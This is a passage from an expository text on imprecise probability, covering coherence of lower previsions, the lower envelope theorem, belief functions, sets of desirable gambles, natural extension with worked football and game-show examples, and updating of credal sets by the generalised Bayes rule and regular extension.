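Suppose that $A$ and $B$ cannot both happen. A person would pay up to 0.3 for a bet on $A$, up to 0.4 for a bet on $B$, and only up to 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if either happens. These prices avoid sure loss. If $A$ has probability 0.3 and $B$ has probability 0.4, none of the three purchases has a negative expected gain, so no combination of them can lose in every outcome. But the bets on $A$ and $B$ together pay exactly what the third bet pays, and the person would pay up to 0.7 for the pair. So 0.6 understates what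 they are willing to pay for the third bet.

Coherence rules this out by requiring that no stated buying price can be raised by combining other bets the person accepts. Formally, it adds one gamble $f_0$ from the list, with a minus sign:

$$\max_x \Big( \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\,[f_i(x) - \underline{E}(f_i)] - \lambda_0\,[f_0(x) - \underline{E}(f_0)] \Big) \ge 0.$$

In the example, $f_0$ is the bet on either event, and all the quantities are 1. The payoffs cancel and leave $-0.7 + 0.6 = -0.1$ in every outcome, so the condition fails. Pelessoni and Vicig distinguish the conditions by the bets each test includes. Avoiding sure loss involves only bets in favour of gambles, coherence adds at most one bet against, and de Finetti's condition for fair prices allows any number of each.

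Coherence also connects gambles that are not bets on single events. Miranda gives the example of Jack, a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. Prize A pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. Prize B pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. Jack would pay up to 5,000 for A and would sell B only for more than 6,000. But if he sold B for 5,000, he would gain 5,000 on green, break even on red and lose 4,000 on black. Buying A for 5,000, which he accepts, has the same results except that he would lose 5,000 on black. So he should be willing to sell B for anything above 5,000.

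The case for coherence is less dramatic than the case for avoiding sure loss, because nobody can force a sure loss on the person who says 0.6. Their mistake is closer to a failure of deduction. Natural extension, the subject of the next section, corrects it by raising the price to 0.7. Coherence only tests whether prices fit together. Miranda distinguishes this internal side of rationality from the external question of whether the prices fit the evidence. A person who has recorded a thousand tosses of a coin could keep vacuous prices for the next toss and still be coherent.

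### Three axioms and the envelope theorem

If a person has a price for every gamble, coherence is equivalent to three axioms, for all gambles $f$ and $g$ and every $\lambda > 0$:

1. $\underline{E}(f) \ge \min f$: the buying price is at least the smallest payoff.
2. $\underline{E}(f+g) \ge \underline{E}(f) + \underline{E}(g)$: the price of a combination is at least the sum of the separate prices (superadditivity).
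3. $\underline{E}(\lambda f) = \lambda\,\underline{E}(f)$: the price is proportional to the stake (positive homogeneity).

Superadditivity allows for hedging. For the slightly bent coin, whose probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, bets on heads and on tails each have a lower expectation of 0.4. Together they pay 1 for certain, so the pair has a lower expectation of 1, which is more than the sum of 0.8. Replacing the inequality in the second axiom with an equality gives de Finetti's fair prices. The axioms also imply that a coherent buying price is never above the selling price, because $0 = \underline{E}(f - f) \ge \underline{E}(f) + \underline{E}(-f) = \underline{E}(f) - \overline{E}(f)$.

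These axioms do not involve probability, but the lower envelope theorem shows that prices satisfy them exactly when the prices are the smallest expectations over some set of distributions. It is easy to see that such prices satisfy the axioms, because the minimum for $f + g$ over a set cannot be less than the sum of the separate minimums over the same set, and the other two axioms follow immediately.

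The other direction uses geometry. With two outcomes, a gamble is a point in the plane whose coordinates are its payoffs, and with $n$ outcomes it is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The gambles with a lower expectation above zero form a convex cone, because by the second and third axioms, adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number produces another. By the first axiom, the cone contains every gamble whose payoffs are all positive.

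For any gamble $f$, subtracting its price gives $h = f - \underline{E}(f)$, which has a lower expectation of zero and so lies on the edge of the cone. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some flat surface passes through $h$ and the origin with the whole cone on one side. This surface consists of the gambles $g$ for which $\sum_x p(x)\,g(x) = 0$, for some fixed numbers $p(x)$. Every gamble with only positive payoffs lies on the same side as the cone, so these numbers can all be nonnegative and rescaled to add up to 1, which makes them a probability distribution. Under this distribution $h$ has expectation zero, so $f$ has expectation $\underline{E}(f)$. Any other gamble minus its own price is also on the edge of the cone, so the gamble's expectation is at least its price. Repeating this for each gamble produces the whole credal set.

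For the bent coin, the gamble that pays 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails has a lower expectation of 1. Subtracting 1 from each payoff leaves 9 and −6. The line through the origin and (9, −6) contains the gambles with expectation zero when heads has probability 0.4, the distribution that gave the minimum expectation.

A similar argument shows that different closed convex sets of distributions give different prices. If two such sets differ, one contains a distribution that lies outside the other. A flat surface separates that distribution from the other set and, with the right choice of sign, defines a gamble whose expectation is lower under that distribution than under any in the other set. The two sets therefore give this gamble different lower expectations.

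De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008), in *n-Monotone Exact Functionals*, restate both consistency conditions in terms of distributions. Prices avoid sure loss if at least one distribution gives every gamble an expectation no lower than its price. They are coherent if each price also equals the smallest expectation that any of these distributions gives the gamble. No distribution gives $A$ at least 0.6 and not-$A$ at least 0.5, so those prices do not avoid sure loss. Many distributions give $A$ at least 0.3 and $B$ at least 0.4, but all of them give the two together at least 0.7, so a price of 0.6 for the two together is too low to be coherent.

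The theorem parallels de Finetti's argument that fair prices must be probabilities, but its premise and conclusion are both weaker. It supports convex sets only for someone who identifies beliefs with prices. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, objects to convexity with the example of a coin that a person knows is strongly biased, without knowing in which direction. Any convex set that includes both biases also includes a probability of 0.5, which the person knows is not the coin's chance of heads. Removing 0.5 would not change any buying or selling price. If the members of the set are candidates for the coin's true chance, Bradley is right to leave 0.5 out, and prices do not fully capture what the person believes.

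### Belief functions, possibility measures and probability boxes

Several other theories of uncertainty describe particular kinds of coherent lower expectation. A belief function, from the work of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, distributes probability over groups of outcomes instead of single outcomes. Suppose a witness says a taxi was blue, with a 0.8 chance that she saw it clearly and a 0.2 chance that her statement is no evidence. The function assigns 0.8 to "blue" and 0.2 to the group of all colours. An event's lower probability is the total assigned to groups wholly inside it, so "blue" has lower probability 0.8 and upper probability 1.

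A possibility measure gives each outcome a degree of possibility, and at least one outcome has degree 1. An event's upper probability is the highest degree among its outcomes. This suits vague statements such as "he is about forty". A probability box sets lower and upper limits on the probability that a quantity is at or below each value. For example, an engineer might judge that a part has a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 of failing within a year, and between 0.3 and 0.6 of failing within five. Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, says probability boxes arise in engineering when there is too little information to identify a full distribution.

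These models are easier to specify than a general credal set, but they leave out some ordinary states of belief. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, considers two tosses of a fair coin that may be connected in any way. Someone might, for instance, place the coin the second time to match the first result, or to be its opposite. Each toss has probability 1/2 of heads. Two heads has a lower probability of 0, and at least one head has a lower probability of 1/2. Belief functions and the lower probabilities of possibility measures all satisfy a condition called 2-monotonicity:

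$$\underline{P}(A \text{ or } B) + \underline{P}(A \text{ and } B) \ge \underline{P}(A) + \underline{P}(B).$$

If $A$ is heads on the first toss and $B$ is heads on the second, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1, so no belief function can represent these judgements, even though they are coherent.

The example also shows that the Choquet integral, a common method for calculating expectations from lower probabilities, can give bounds that are too wide. For the number of heads, it adds the lower probability of at least one head to the lower probability of two, which gives a lower bound of 1/2. The corresponding upper bound is 3/2. But both tosses are fair, so the expected number of heads is exactly 1. Walley reports that most of the coherent lower probabilities he has met in applications are not 2-monotone.

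Belief functions are special cases of lower expectations only as descriptions of belief at a given time. As Cuzzolin explains, a theory of uncertainty consists of a way to represent beliefs and a way to reason with them, and belief functions come with their own method for combining evidence, Dempster's rule.

### Desirable gambles

Lower expectations are not the most general model either. Since a buying price leaves open whether a person would trade at exactly that price, it says nothing about gambles on the edge of the cone. A more detailed model lists the gambles that the person strictly prefers to doing nothing. De Cooman and Miranda (2014), in *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles*, call such a set $\mathcal{D}$ coherent if it meets three conditions:

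1. The gamble that always pays 0 is not in $\mathcal{D}$.
2. Every gamble that cannot lose and might win is in $\mathcal{D}$.
3. Adding gambles in $\mathcal{D}$, or multiplying one by a positive number, produces another gamble in $\mathcal{D}$.

Together these conditions exclude any gamble with no possible gain. The set also determines preferences, since a person strictly prefers $f$ to $g$ when swapping $g$ for $f$ is desirable, which means $f - g$ is in $\mathcal{D}$. A single distribution corresponds to a set that contains either $f$ or $-f$ for every gamble $f$ other than 0, except possibly those with zero expectation. Kaplan and Joyce deny that rationality requires this completeness.

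A gamble with a positive lower expectation is always desirable, and one with a negative lower expectation never is. If the lower expectation is zero, one coherent set of desirable gambles can include the gamble and another can omit it, even though both sets give the same lower and upper expectations for every gamble. De Cooman and Miranda illustrate this with two quantities that can each be $a$ or $b$, where the first has probability zero of being $a$. Consider a gamble that pays 2 if both are $a$, loses 1 if only the first is, and otherwise pays nothing. Its lower and upper expectations are both zero. One coherent set omits this gamble, while another includes it along with every gamble that pays nothing when the first quantity is $b$ and has payoffs adding up to more than zero when it is $a$.

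This difference matters if the first quantity turns out to be $a$ after all. To update a set of desirable gambles, a person keeps the gambles they would already have wanted if all payoffs were zero unless the observed event happens. Although both sets give the same original prices, after updating, the set that omits the gamble leads to vacuous beliefs about the second quantity, while the set that includes it gives $a$ and $b$ probability 1/2 each.

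With credal sets, the problem with events of probability zero arises whenever an event's *lower* probability is zero, even if the event is not rare. In Walley's example of two connected tosses, "both tosses come out the same" has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1. Someone could easily observe this, yet the prices do not determine what they should then believe. Any lower probability from 0 to 1/2 for "both heads" would then be coherent with the prices.

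### Linear utility

The third condition on desirable gambles and the homogeneity axiom both assume that doubling a bet doubles its value. But someone who would pay 0.4 euros for a chance at 1 euro might not be willing to pay 40,000 for the same chance at 100,000. Miranda therefore gives Jack 50,000 euros in earlier winnings, so that the prizes are small compared with what he already has.

One remedy is to pay in tickets for a single-prize lottery, where each ticket adds equally to the chance of winning. This works for people who value known chances in proportion to their size. Pelessoni and Vicig change the axioms instead. Their centred convex previsions let the buying price grow more slowly than the stake, so that $\underline{E}(\lambda f) \le \lambda\,\underline{E}(f)$ when $\lambda > 1$. They use this to model risk aversion and, in finance, the difficulty of selling large holdings. Such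 prices still avoid sure loss and lie between a gamble's smallest and largest payoffs, but they need not be coherent. Prices can therefore make sense without linear utility, although the exact match between prices and credal sets requires it.

### Do bets reveal beliefs?

One argument against credal sets starts from the fact that people can be forced to bet. Bradley uses a version of Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 70 that are yellow or blue. A very cautious person might refuse to pay anything for a bet on yellow or on blue. If they must take one side of every bet, refusing to pay 0.1 for a bet on yellow means paying 0.9 for a bet against it, and likewise for blue. They would also pay 0.6 for a bet against red. The three bets cost 2.4 and always pay 2 in total, so the person is certain to lose 0.4.

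Bradley replies that the loss comes from the rule that they must take a side. The rule treats a refusal to bet on yellow as a sign that the evidence counts against yellow, even though the evidence may only lack weight.

Jon Williamson makes the opposite complaint about bets that people are free to decline. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he argues that a person may turn down everything except extremely favourable odds, and that we learn little about their beliefs from this, whereas we do learn something from a single price at which they would take either side. The encyclopedia answers with Kaplan's point that someone who names 0.8 only because they must name some number need not have had a reason to choose 0.8. Bradley adds that people could also be forced to bet only at prices of 0 and 1. They would then have to treat every proposition as certainly true or certainly false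 to avoid a sure loss, but nobody would conclude that they were certain of everything.

Williamson is right that a wide gap between buying and selling prices can have many causes, including dislike of gambling and distrust of the other party. His own method avoids this ambiguity but introduces another, because a single price does not show the weight of the evidence behind it. Neither kind of price can define belief on its own. The encyclopedia suggests treating degrees of belief as whatever psychological states guide decisions, assertions and reasoning, so betting is one of several signs of them. It also mentions a proposal by Lena Eriksson and Alan Hájek to take degree of belief as a basic concept that needs no definition.

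If prices are only evidence of beliefs, a sure loss shows that something is wrong with a person's bets, but showing that something is wrong with their beliefs takes a further argument. Bradley, who keeps bets and beliefs separate, gives a different reason for using sets of probability distributions rather than sets of some other kind of function. The set should narrow as evidence accumulates, and in the ideal case it should shrink to a single probability distribution. This reason doesn't rely on bets, but it assumes that the Bayesian is right about what to believe when the evidence is good.

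## Natural extension and what partial judgements imply

Hardly anyone can state a buying price for every gamble, so people usually begin with a few judgements, such as that one event is more likely than another or that a bet is worth taking at certain odds. Natural extension derives what these judgements imply about all other gambles. It gives the least committal coherent belief state that contains them, so any stronger conclusion requires a new judgement.

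### A football match

Walley illustrates the method with a football match that the home team may win, draw or lose. Someone who knows a little about the teams judges that the home team will probably not win, that a win is more probable than a draw, and that a draw is more probable than a loss. Walley also lists judgements this person might add, including a willingness to bet on a loss at odds of 4 to 1, which means staking 1 unit to gain 4. This is the same rate as paying 0.2 for a bet that pays 1.

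We next translate the judgements into bets. Someone who judges "probably not a win" is willing to bet against a win at even odds. Someone who judges "a win is more probable than a draw" is willing to give up 1 unit if the match is drawn in return for 1 unit if the home team wins. Let $W$, $D$ and $L$ be bets that pay 1 on a win, a draw and a loss, and let $w$, $d$ and $l$ be the probabilities of these results.

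| Judgement | Accepted gamble | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Probably not a win | $1/2 - W$ | $w \le 1/2$ |
| Win more probable than draw | $W - D$ | $w \ge d$ |
| Draw more probable than loss | $D - L$ | $d \ge l$ |
| Bet on a loss at 4 to 1 | $L - 0.2$ | $l \ge 0.2$ |

The conditions allow ties, but "more probable" does not. Walley later reworded the comparisons as "at least as probable as", which matches the conditions exactly. The difference does not affect the prices, because they are limits.

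The distributions that meet all four conditions form a four-sided region. Its corners are enough to calculate any lower or upper expectation. The last column assumes a league that awards 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw.

| Win | Draw | Loss | Expectation of $W - D$ | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
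| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 |

A win therefore has a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 0.4, and a loss between 0.2 and 1/3. The home team's expected number of points is between 1.33 and 1.8. Without the bet on a loss, the upper probability of a draw would be 1/2 and the lower probability of a loss would be 0, but the bounds for a win would be the same.

A Bayesian would need to pick one distribution from the region. The maximum entropy rule gives 1/3 for each result. Walley objects that the rule would give the same distribution for someone who had made no judgements about the match.

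### Deriving a bound from bets

Nobody stated a lower limit for the probability of a win, yet the judgements imply one. It is possible to derive it without mentioning distributions, by combining two of the accepted gambles:

| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 of $W - D$ | 2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| 1/3 of $D - L$ | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The total equals the net payoff from paying 1/3 for a bet on a win. Anyone who accepts the two comparisons should therefore accept that purchase. The judgements do not support a higher price, because the distribution that gives each result probability 1/3 satisfies all of them.

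Upper bounds work the same way. Half of $W - D$ plus half of $L - 0.2$ pays 0.4 if the home team wins or loses and costs 0.6 if it draws. This is equivalent to selling a bet on a draw for 0.4, so 0.4 is the upper probability of a draw.

### Three equivalent forms

Suppose a person accepts the gambles $f_1, \dots, f_n$. (If they have stated a buying price, the accepted gamble is the original one minus its price.) Natural extension adds every gamble that does at least as well, whatever happens, as some combination of these:

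$$\mathcal{E} = \Big\{ g : g \ge \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i f_i \text{ for some } \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\}.$$

The natural extension is the smallest convex cone that contains the accepted gambles and all gambles without a negative payoff. A model of strict preference would differ only at the cone's boundary, and this difference does not affect prices.

The lower expectation of any gamble $f$ is then the highest price $\mu$ at which buying it falls inside the cone:

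$$\underline{E}(f) = \max\Big\{ \mu : f - \mu \ge \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i f_i \text{ for some } \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\}.$$

The new purchase only has to do at least as well as the combination in every outcome. Miranda's contestant Jack will pay up to 5,000 euros for prize A and, say, up to 4,000 for prize B, which pays nothing for a green ball, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. The host then offers a third prize, which pays 2,000 for green, 3,000 for red and 4,000 for black. Buying a fifth of B for 800 loses 800 on green, gains 200 on red and gains 1,000 on black. Buying the new prize for 2,800 gives the same results on green and red, but gains 1,200 on black. Jack should therefore be willing to pay 2,800 for it, and Miranda shows that his earlier prices don't commit him to paying more.

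The same number is also the smallest expectation of $f$ over all distributions that satisfy the judgements:

$$\underline{E}(f) = \min\Big\{ \sum_x p(x) f(x) : \sum_x p(x) f_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i \Big\},$$

where the $p(x)$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. For Jack, the minimum occurs when green has probability 0.2 and red 0.8.

The price formula and the distribution formula are both linear programs, which means that they maximise or minimise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. They are also duals of each other. The program for prices has a variable $\lambda_i$ for each judgement and a constraint for each outcome, while the program for distributions has a variable $p(x)$ for each outcome and a constraint for each judgement. It is easy to see that no price supported by the bets can exceed an expectation allowed by the judgements. If $p$ satisfies the judgements, taking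 expectations on both sides of the price constraint gives

$$E_p(f) - \mu \ge \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i E_p(f_i) \ge 0.$$

By the duality theorem of linear programming, the highest such price equals the lowest such expectation, provided at least one distribution satisfies the judgements. Every bound therefore has a short proof consisting of the weights $\lambda_i$, which show that the judgements support the price, and a single distribution, which shows that they support no higher price.

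The weights also show which judgements matter. In the derivation for a win, only the two comparisons have positive weights, so the person could withdraw "probably not a win" and the bet on a loss without changing the lower probability of 1/3. For the upper probability of a draw, the bet on a loss has a weight of 1/2. Raising its price from 0.2 to 0.22 would therefore lower the upper probability by half as much, from 0.4 to 0.39.

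### The parallel with logic

De Cooman and Miranda compare natural extension to deduction in propositional logic:

| Propositional logic | Desirable gambles |
|---|---|
| Consistent | No combination of accepted gambles rules out any gain |
| Deductively closed | Coherent |
| Deductive closure | Natural extension |

In logic, the deductive closure of some premises is the smallest set of propositions that contains them and everything that follows from them. Similarly, the gambles that belong to every coherent set containing the assessments form the smallest such set. Adding a judgement, like adding a premise in logic, never removes a conclusion, so it can narrow the bounds but cannot widen them.

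De Cooman and Miranda also show that propositional logic is a special case. Accepting a proposition corresponds to being willing to bet on it at any price below 1. Suppose a person accepts both $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$". If they paid 1 for a bet on each, they could never gain, and they would lose 1 whenever $q$ was false, because exactly one of the two accepted propositions would then be false. Paying 1 for a bet on $q$ loses 1 if $q$ is false and nothing otherwise, so it never does worse than the pair. The person should therefore accept $q$, which is modus ponens.

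The parallel extends to contradictions, which imply every proposition in classical logic. If a person's prices do not avoid sure loss, then for any gamble and any price, a large enough multiple of the losing combination is worse than buying the gamble at that price. The formula therefore gives every gamble an infinite buying price, so Miranda recommends checking for sure loss before calculating anything else.

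### Information that intervals leave out

The football judgements imply more than the three intervals they produce, which are 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 2/5 for a draw and 1/5 to 1/3 for a loss. These intervals allow a win to have probability 1/3, a draw 2/5 and a loss 4/15, which would make a draw more probable than a win, something the person explicitly denied.

As a result, the gamble $W - D$ has a lower expectation of 0 under the judgements but only −1/15 under the intervals, even though the two belief states agree about every event. Someone who knew only the intervals might want a payment of up to 1/15 before exchanging a bet on a draw for a bet on a win, while the person who made the judgements would exchange them for any payment, however small. Walley finds a larger drop in the lower expectation, from 0 to −1/6, without the bet on a loss.

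The missing information also matters after an observation. If the person learns only that the home team did not lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2 under the judgements but 5/11 under the intervals.

### Computation

The football example can be solved by hand, but larger problems need a computer. In *Improved Linear Programming Methods for Checking Avoiding Sure Loss*, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018) compared three algorithms for the preliminary check on randomly generated sets of gambles. If a losing combination exists, multiplying its stakes makes the loss arbitrarily large. The linear program's minimum is therefore either zero or unbounded, and an algorithm that detects a negative value before finishing can stop early. For small problems, the choice of algorithm made no tangible difference. For large ones, an improved primal-dual method, which moves through the interior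 of the region of possible solutions, was at least three times faster than the alternatives. The older simplex method moves between corners of that region and can stall, because one form of this problem has only one corner.

The main difficulty is the number of outcomes, and faster algorithms do not remove it. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, and without special structure the linear program needs a constraint for each. Walley suggests using simpler formulas that give valid but wider bounds, or restricting the model to a type that has an explicit solution. For example, when a coherent lower probability is 2-monotone, the Choquet integral gives the natural extension exactly.

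Simpler formulas can give much less precise results. Walley mentions INFERNO, an expert system for diagnosing faults on oil rigs, which passed simple constraints from one probability to the next. Its conclusions were valid but, in his view, often too weak to be useful. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2017) studies weaker consistency conditions, including one that compares a gamble with only one accepted bet at a time. In the football example, this condition would reduce the lower probability of a win from 1/3 to 0, because no single judgement implies that a win is possible. Pelessoni and Vicig regard such vagueness as a reason not to replace coherence with the weaker conditions in general, but they identify cases where the results coincide and the calculation is easier.

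### Unknown dependence

Natural extension can also combine probabilities for separate events when nobody knows how the events are related. Suppose a main pump fails with probability 0.05 and its backup with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.005. But the pumps may share a power supply, or an engineer may service one whenever the other is under strain.

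Without a judgement about the connection, the probability that both fail can be anything from 0 to 0.05. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For any two events $A$ and $B$ that can each happen with or without the other, they are

$$\underline{P}(A \text{ and } B) = \max\{0,\ \underline{P}(A) + \underline{P}(B) - 1\},$$

$$\overline{P}(A \text{ and } B) = \min\{\overline{P}(A),\ \overline{P}(B)\}.$$

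The lower bound holds because a bet on both events always pays at least the combined payoff of separate bets on $A$ and $B$, minus 1, so it is worth at least the sum of their prices minus 1. The upper bound holds because the bet on both never pays more than either separate bet. No tighter bounds follow, because the probabilities of $A$ and $B$ are compatible with any overlap within these limits.

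For the pumps, the upper bound is ten times the figure for independent failures, so an engineer who assumes independence without evidence may underestimate the danger by that factor.

### Are the bounds too wide?

A common complaint about natural extension is that its cautious conclusions are often useless. Suppose a process has 100 steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.99. Without assumptions about how the steps are related, natural extension only places the probability that they all succeed between 0 and 0.99. Assuming independence gives about 0.37.

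Walley considers an example from Wilson and Moral that seems harder to accept, because a tiny doubt appears to remove a whole inference. An expert judges that $B$ is certain given $A$, and that $C$ has a probability of at least 0.999 given $B$. If that lower bound were 1, $C$ would be certain given $A$. With 0.999, natural extension allows $C$ to have any probability from 0 to 1 given $A$.

Let $A$ mean that an animal is a penguin, $B$ that it is a bird and $C$ that it can fly. All penguins are birds, and suppose 99.9% of birds can fly. If penguins are the other 0.1%, both judgements are correct and no penguin can fly. Any method that inferred even a small positive lower probability of flight from these two judgements alone would be wrong about penguins.

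Walley generalises this into the principle that further judgements consistent with the original ones should also be consistent with whatever a method infers from the original ones. Natural extension gives the most precise inferences that satisfy this principle, where consistency means avoiding sure loss. The width of a bound therefore comes from the judgements, and adding the missing judgement narrows it. If the expert judges that $A$ has a probability of at least 0.01 given $B$, the exceptions can make up at most a tenth of the cases of $A$, so $C$ has a probability of at least 0.9 given $A$. If the expert judges $A$ and $C$ to be independent given $B$, the lower probability of $C$ given $A$ rises to 0.999.

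This answers the complaint only for people who accept the principle. Maximum entropy violates it. Applied to the football judgements, it gives a win probability of 1/3, although the person could consistently add that the probability is exactly 0.4. A defender of maximum entropy would reply that the person should then withdraw the first conclusion and recalculate, as people ordinarily do when an assumption turns out to be false. The disagreement is about whether an inference may rest on unstated assumptions. Walley's principle is persuasive where someone will act on the result before anyone can correct it, as with the pumps. It is less helpful to a person who has to choose now and has no further judgement to offer.

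Walley accepts that complex problems may need default assumptions such as independence, but wants them to be explicit and easy to withdraw. He recommends calculating the results with and without them, so that users can see how much of the precision comes from the assumptions.

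## Updating a set of probabilities, and why it can widen

Natural extension gives the implications of a person's judgements before any new evidence arrives. When evidence arrives, the person updates as in the Bayesian account, but starts from a credal set instead of a single prior. They update each distribution in the set by Bayes's rule, and the updated distributions form the new credal set.

In the football example, suppose the person hears that the home team did not lose. Conditioning the four corner distributions gives:

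| Win | Draw | Loss | Win, given no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1/2 |

The probability of a win was between 1/3 and 1/2 and is now between 1/2 and 2/3. The evidence has moved the interval without changing its width. Other evidence can narrow or widen an interval, and some observations widen it whatever their result.

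### The generalised Bayes rule

Prices lead to the same answer. De Bock (2018), in *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces*, interprets a lower expectation conditional on $B$ as the highest price at which a person would buy a gamble if the deal is off unless $B$ happens. Let $I_B$ be 1 if $B$ happens and 0 otherwise. Buying $f$ for $\mu$ on these terms has the net payoff $I_B(f-\mu)$. The generalised Bayes rule sets the conditional lower expectation equal to the $\mu$ for which

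$$\underline{E}\big(I_B\,[f-\mu]\big)=0.$$

The purchase has a positive lower expectation at any lower price, so the person already wants it, and a negative one at any higher price. For example, a bet on a win that is called off if the home team loses has a lower expectation of 1/15 at a price of 0.4, zero at 0.5 and −0.08 at 0.6. The conditional lower probability of a win is therefore 0.5, as in the table.

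The rule always agrees with updating the distributions one by one, provided the lower probability of $B$ is positive. For any distribution $p$ in the set,

$$E_p\big(I_B\,[f-\mu]\big)=p(B)\,\big[E_p(f\mid B)-\mu\big].$$

Since $p(B)$ is positive, each expectation has the same sign as its bracketed term. The smallest of these expectations is therefore zero exactly when $\mu$ is the smallest conditional expectation that any distribution in the set gives $f$.

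The rule also lets us calculate conditional lower expectations with any method that calculates unconditional ones. As De Bock explains in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, the lower expectation of the called-off purchase falls steadily as $\mu$ rises, so a computer can find the right price by repeatedly halving an interval.

Updating each distribution in a set separately is harder to justify than updating a single distribution. Bas van Fraassen's axioms force a person with one distribution to condition on what they learn, but Grove (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, shows that these axioms are far from sufficient for sets. A considerably longer list is sufficient, but Grove finds it less compelling, and dropping any of its axioms allows other methods of updating.

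### Three prisoners and two rival rules

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare the generalised Bayes rule with two rules that other authors devised for belief functions. Dempster's rule divides upper probabilities, and the geometric rule divides lower ones:

$$\text{Dempster: } \overline{P}(A\mid B)=\frac{\overline{P}(A\cap B)}{\overline{P}(B)}, \qquad \text{geometric: } \underline{P}(A\mid B)=\frac{\underline{P}(A\cap B)}{\underline{P}(B)}.$$

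They test the rules on an old puzzle. Ann, Ben and Carl are on death row, and a random draw has selected one of them for parole. Ann asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names Ben. If Carl is the one to live, the guard had to name Ben. If Ann is, the guard had a choice, and nobody knows the probability $\delta$ that he would then name Ben. Ann's probability of living is

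$$\frac{\delta/3}{\delta/3+1/3}=\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

As $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1, this runs from 0 to 1/2, so the generalised Bayes rule gives the interval $[0, 1/2]$. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 and the geometric rule gives 0. By symmetry, each rule gives the same answer if the guard names Carl.

Both rivals therefore lead to a sure loss. Before the guard speaks, Ann's probability of living is exactly 1/3, so she would sell a bet on her survival for 0.35. If she follows Dempster's rule, she will buy it back for 0.45 whichever name she hears, and lose 0.1. Gong and Meng trace the mistake to two incompatible assumptions. Dempster's rule in effect assumes that, if Ann was to live, the guard was certain to name Ben when he names Ben, and certain to name Carl when he names Carl.

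The generalised Bayes rule cannot produce such a loss. Under each distribution, the probability of an event is an average of its probabilities given the possible results:

$$p(A)=\sum_B p(B)\,p(A\mid B).$$

An average cannot lie below all of its components or above all of them, so the updated intervals cannot all lie on one side of the original. For the same reason, they cannot all lie inside it and be narrower, which Gong and Meng call contraction. But they can all be wider. Ann's probability, for example, goes from exactly 1/3 to anything between 0 and 1/2, whichever name she hears. *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (2021) develops another updating rule and gives conditions under which that rule contracts, widens or leads to a sure loss.

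### Evidence with lower probability zero

The generalised Bayes rule applies only when the evidence has a positive lower probability. In Walley's example of the two connected tosses, the event "both tosses come out the same" has a lower probability of 0, so the rule does not apply. Let $q$ be the probability of two heads. Because both tosses are fair, two tails also has probability $q$, so the event has probability $2q$, where $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

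Suppose we now buy a bet on two heads for $\mu$, and the bet is called off if the tosses differ. Its expectation is $q(1-\mu)-q\mu=q(1-2\mu)$. For every $\mu$ up to 1/2, the minimum is zero, at $q=0$. The equation in the generalised Bayes rule therefore has many solutions and no longer determines the conditional price.

One response is to take the least committal answer. The distribution with $q=0$ puts no limits on what to believe if the tosses match, so natural extension gives two heads a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. Another response, regular extension, is to discard the distributions that gave the observed event probability zero and condition the rest:

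$$\underline{R}(f\mid B)=\inf\{E_p(f\mid B) : p\in\mathcal{M},\ p(B)>0\}.$$

Every remaining distribution gives two heads a conditional probability of $q/(2q)=1/2$, so regular extension gives exactly 1/2. The largest solution of the equation is also 1/2. De Bock shows that the largest solution equals the regular extension whenever the upper probability of $B$ is positive.

De Bock argues that an observation counts against any distribution that gave it probability zero, but accepts that relying on this is a matter of personal preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds regular extension into its definition of updating. Regular extension is also stable in the example of the two tosses. If the person raised the lower limit on $q$ from zero to one in a million, the generalised Bayes rule would apply and give 1/2. With the limit at zero, natural extension gives a completely different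 answer, even though nobody could detect the difference between the two limits. A drawback of regular extension is that it rejects a distribution that gave the observation no chance but keeps one that gave it a chance of one in a million, although the observation counts against both.

If the upper probability of the observed event is also zero, regular extension leaves no distributions. The person can then become vacuous about everything except the observed event, or use conditional beliefs they stated separately. For example, a doctor might have definite views about patients with a certain mutation while giving the mutation probability zero. De Bock would have the doctor keep those views if the mutation were observed.

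### Infinitely many possible results

If a person would accept a gamble after learning the result of an observation, whatever that result is, it seems they should also accept it beforehand. With finitely many results, this follows from coherence, because the gamble is the sum of its called-off versions, one for each result. Coherence only covers finite combinations of bets, so the infinite case requires a further principle, called conglomerability.

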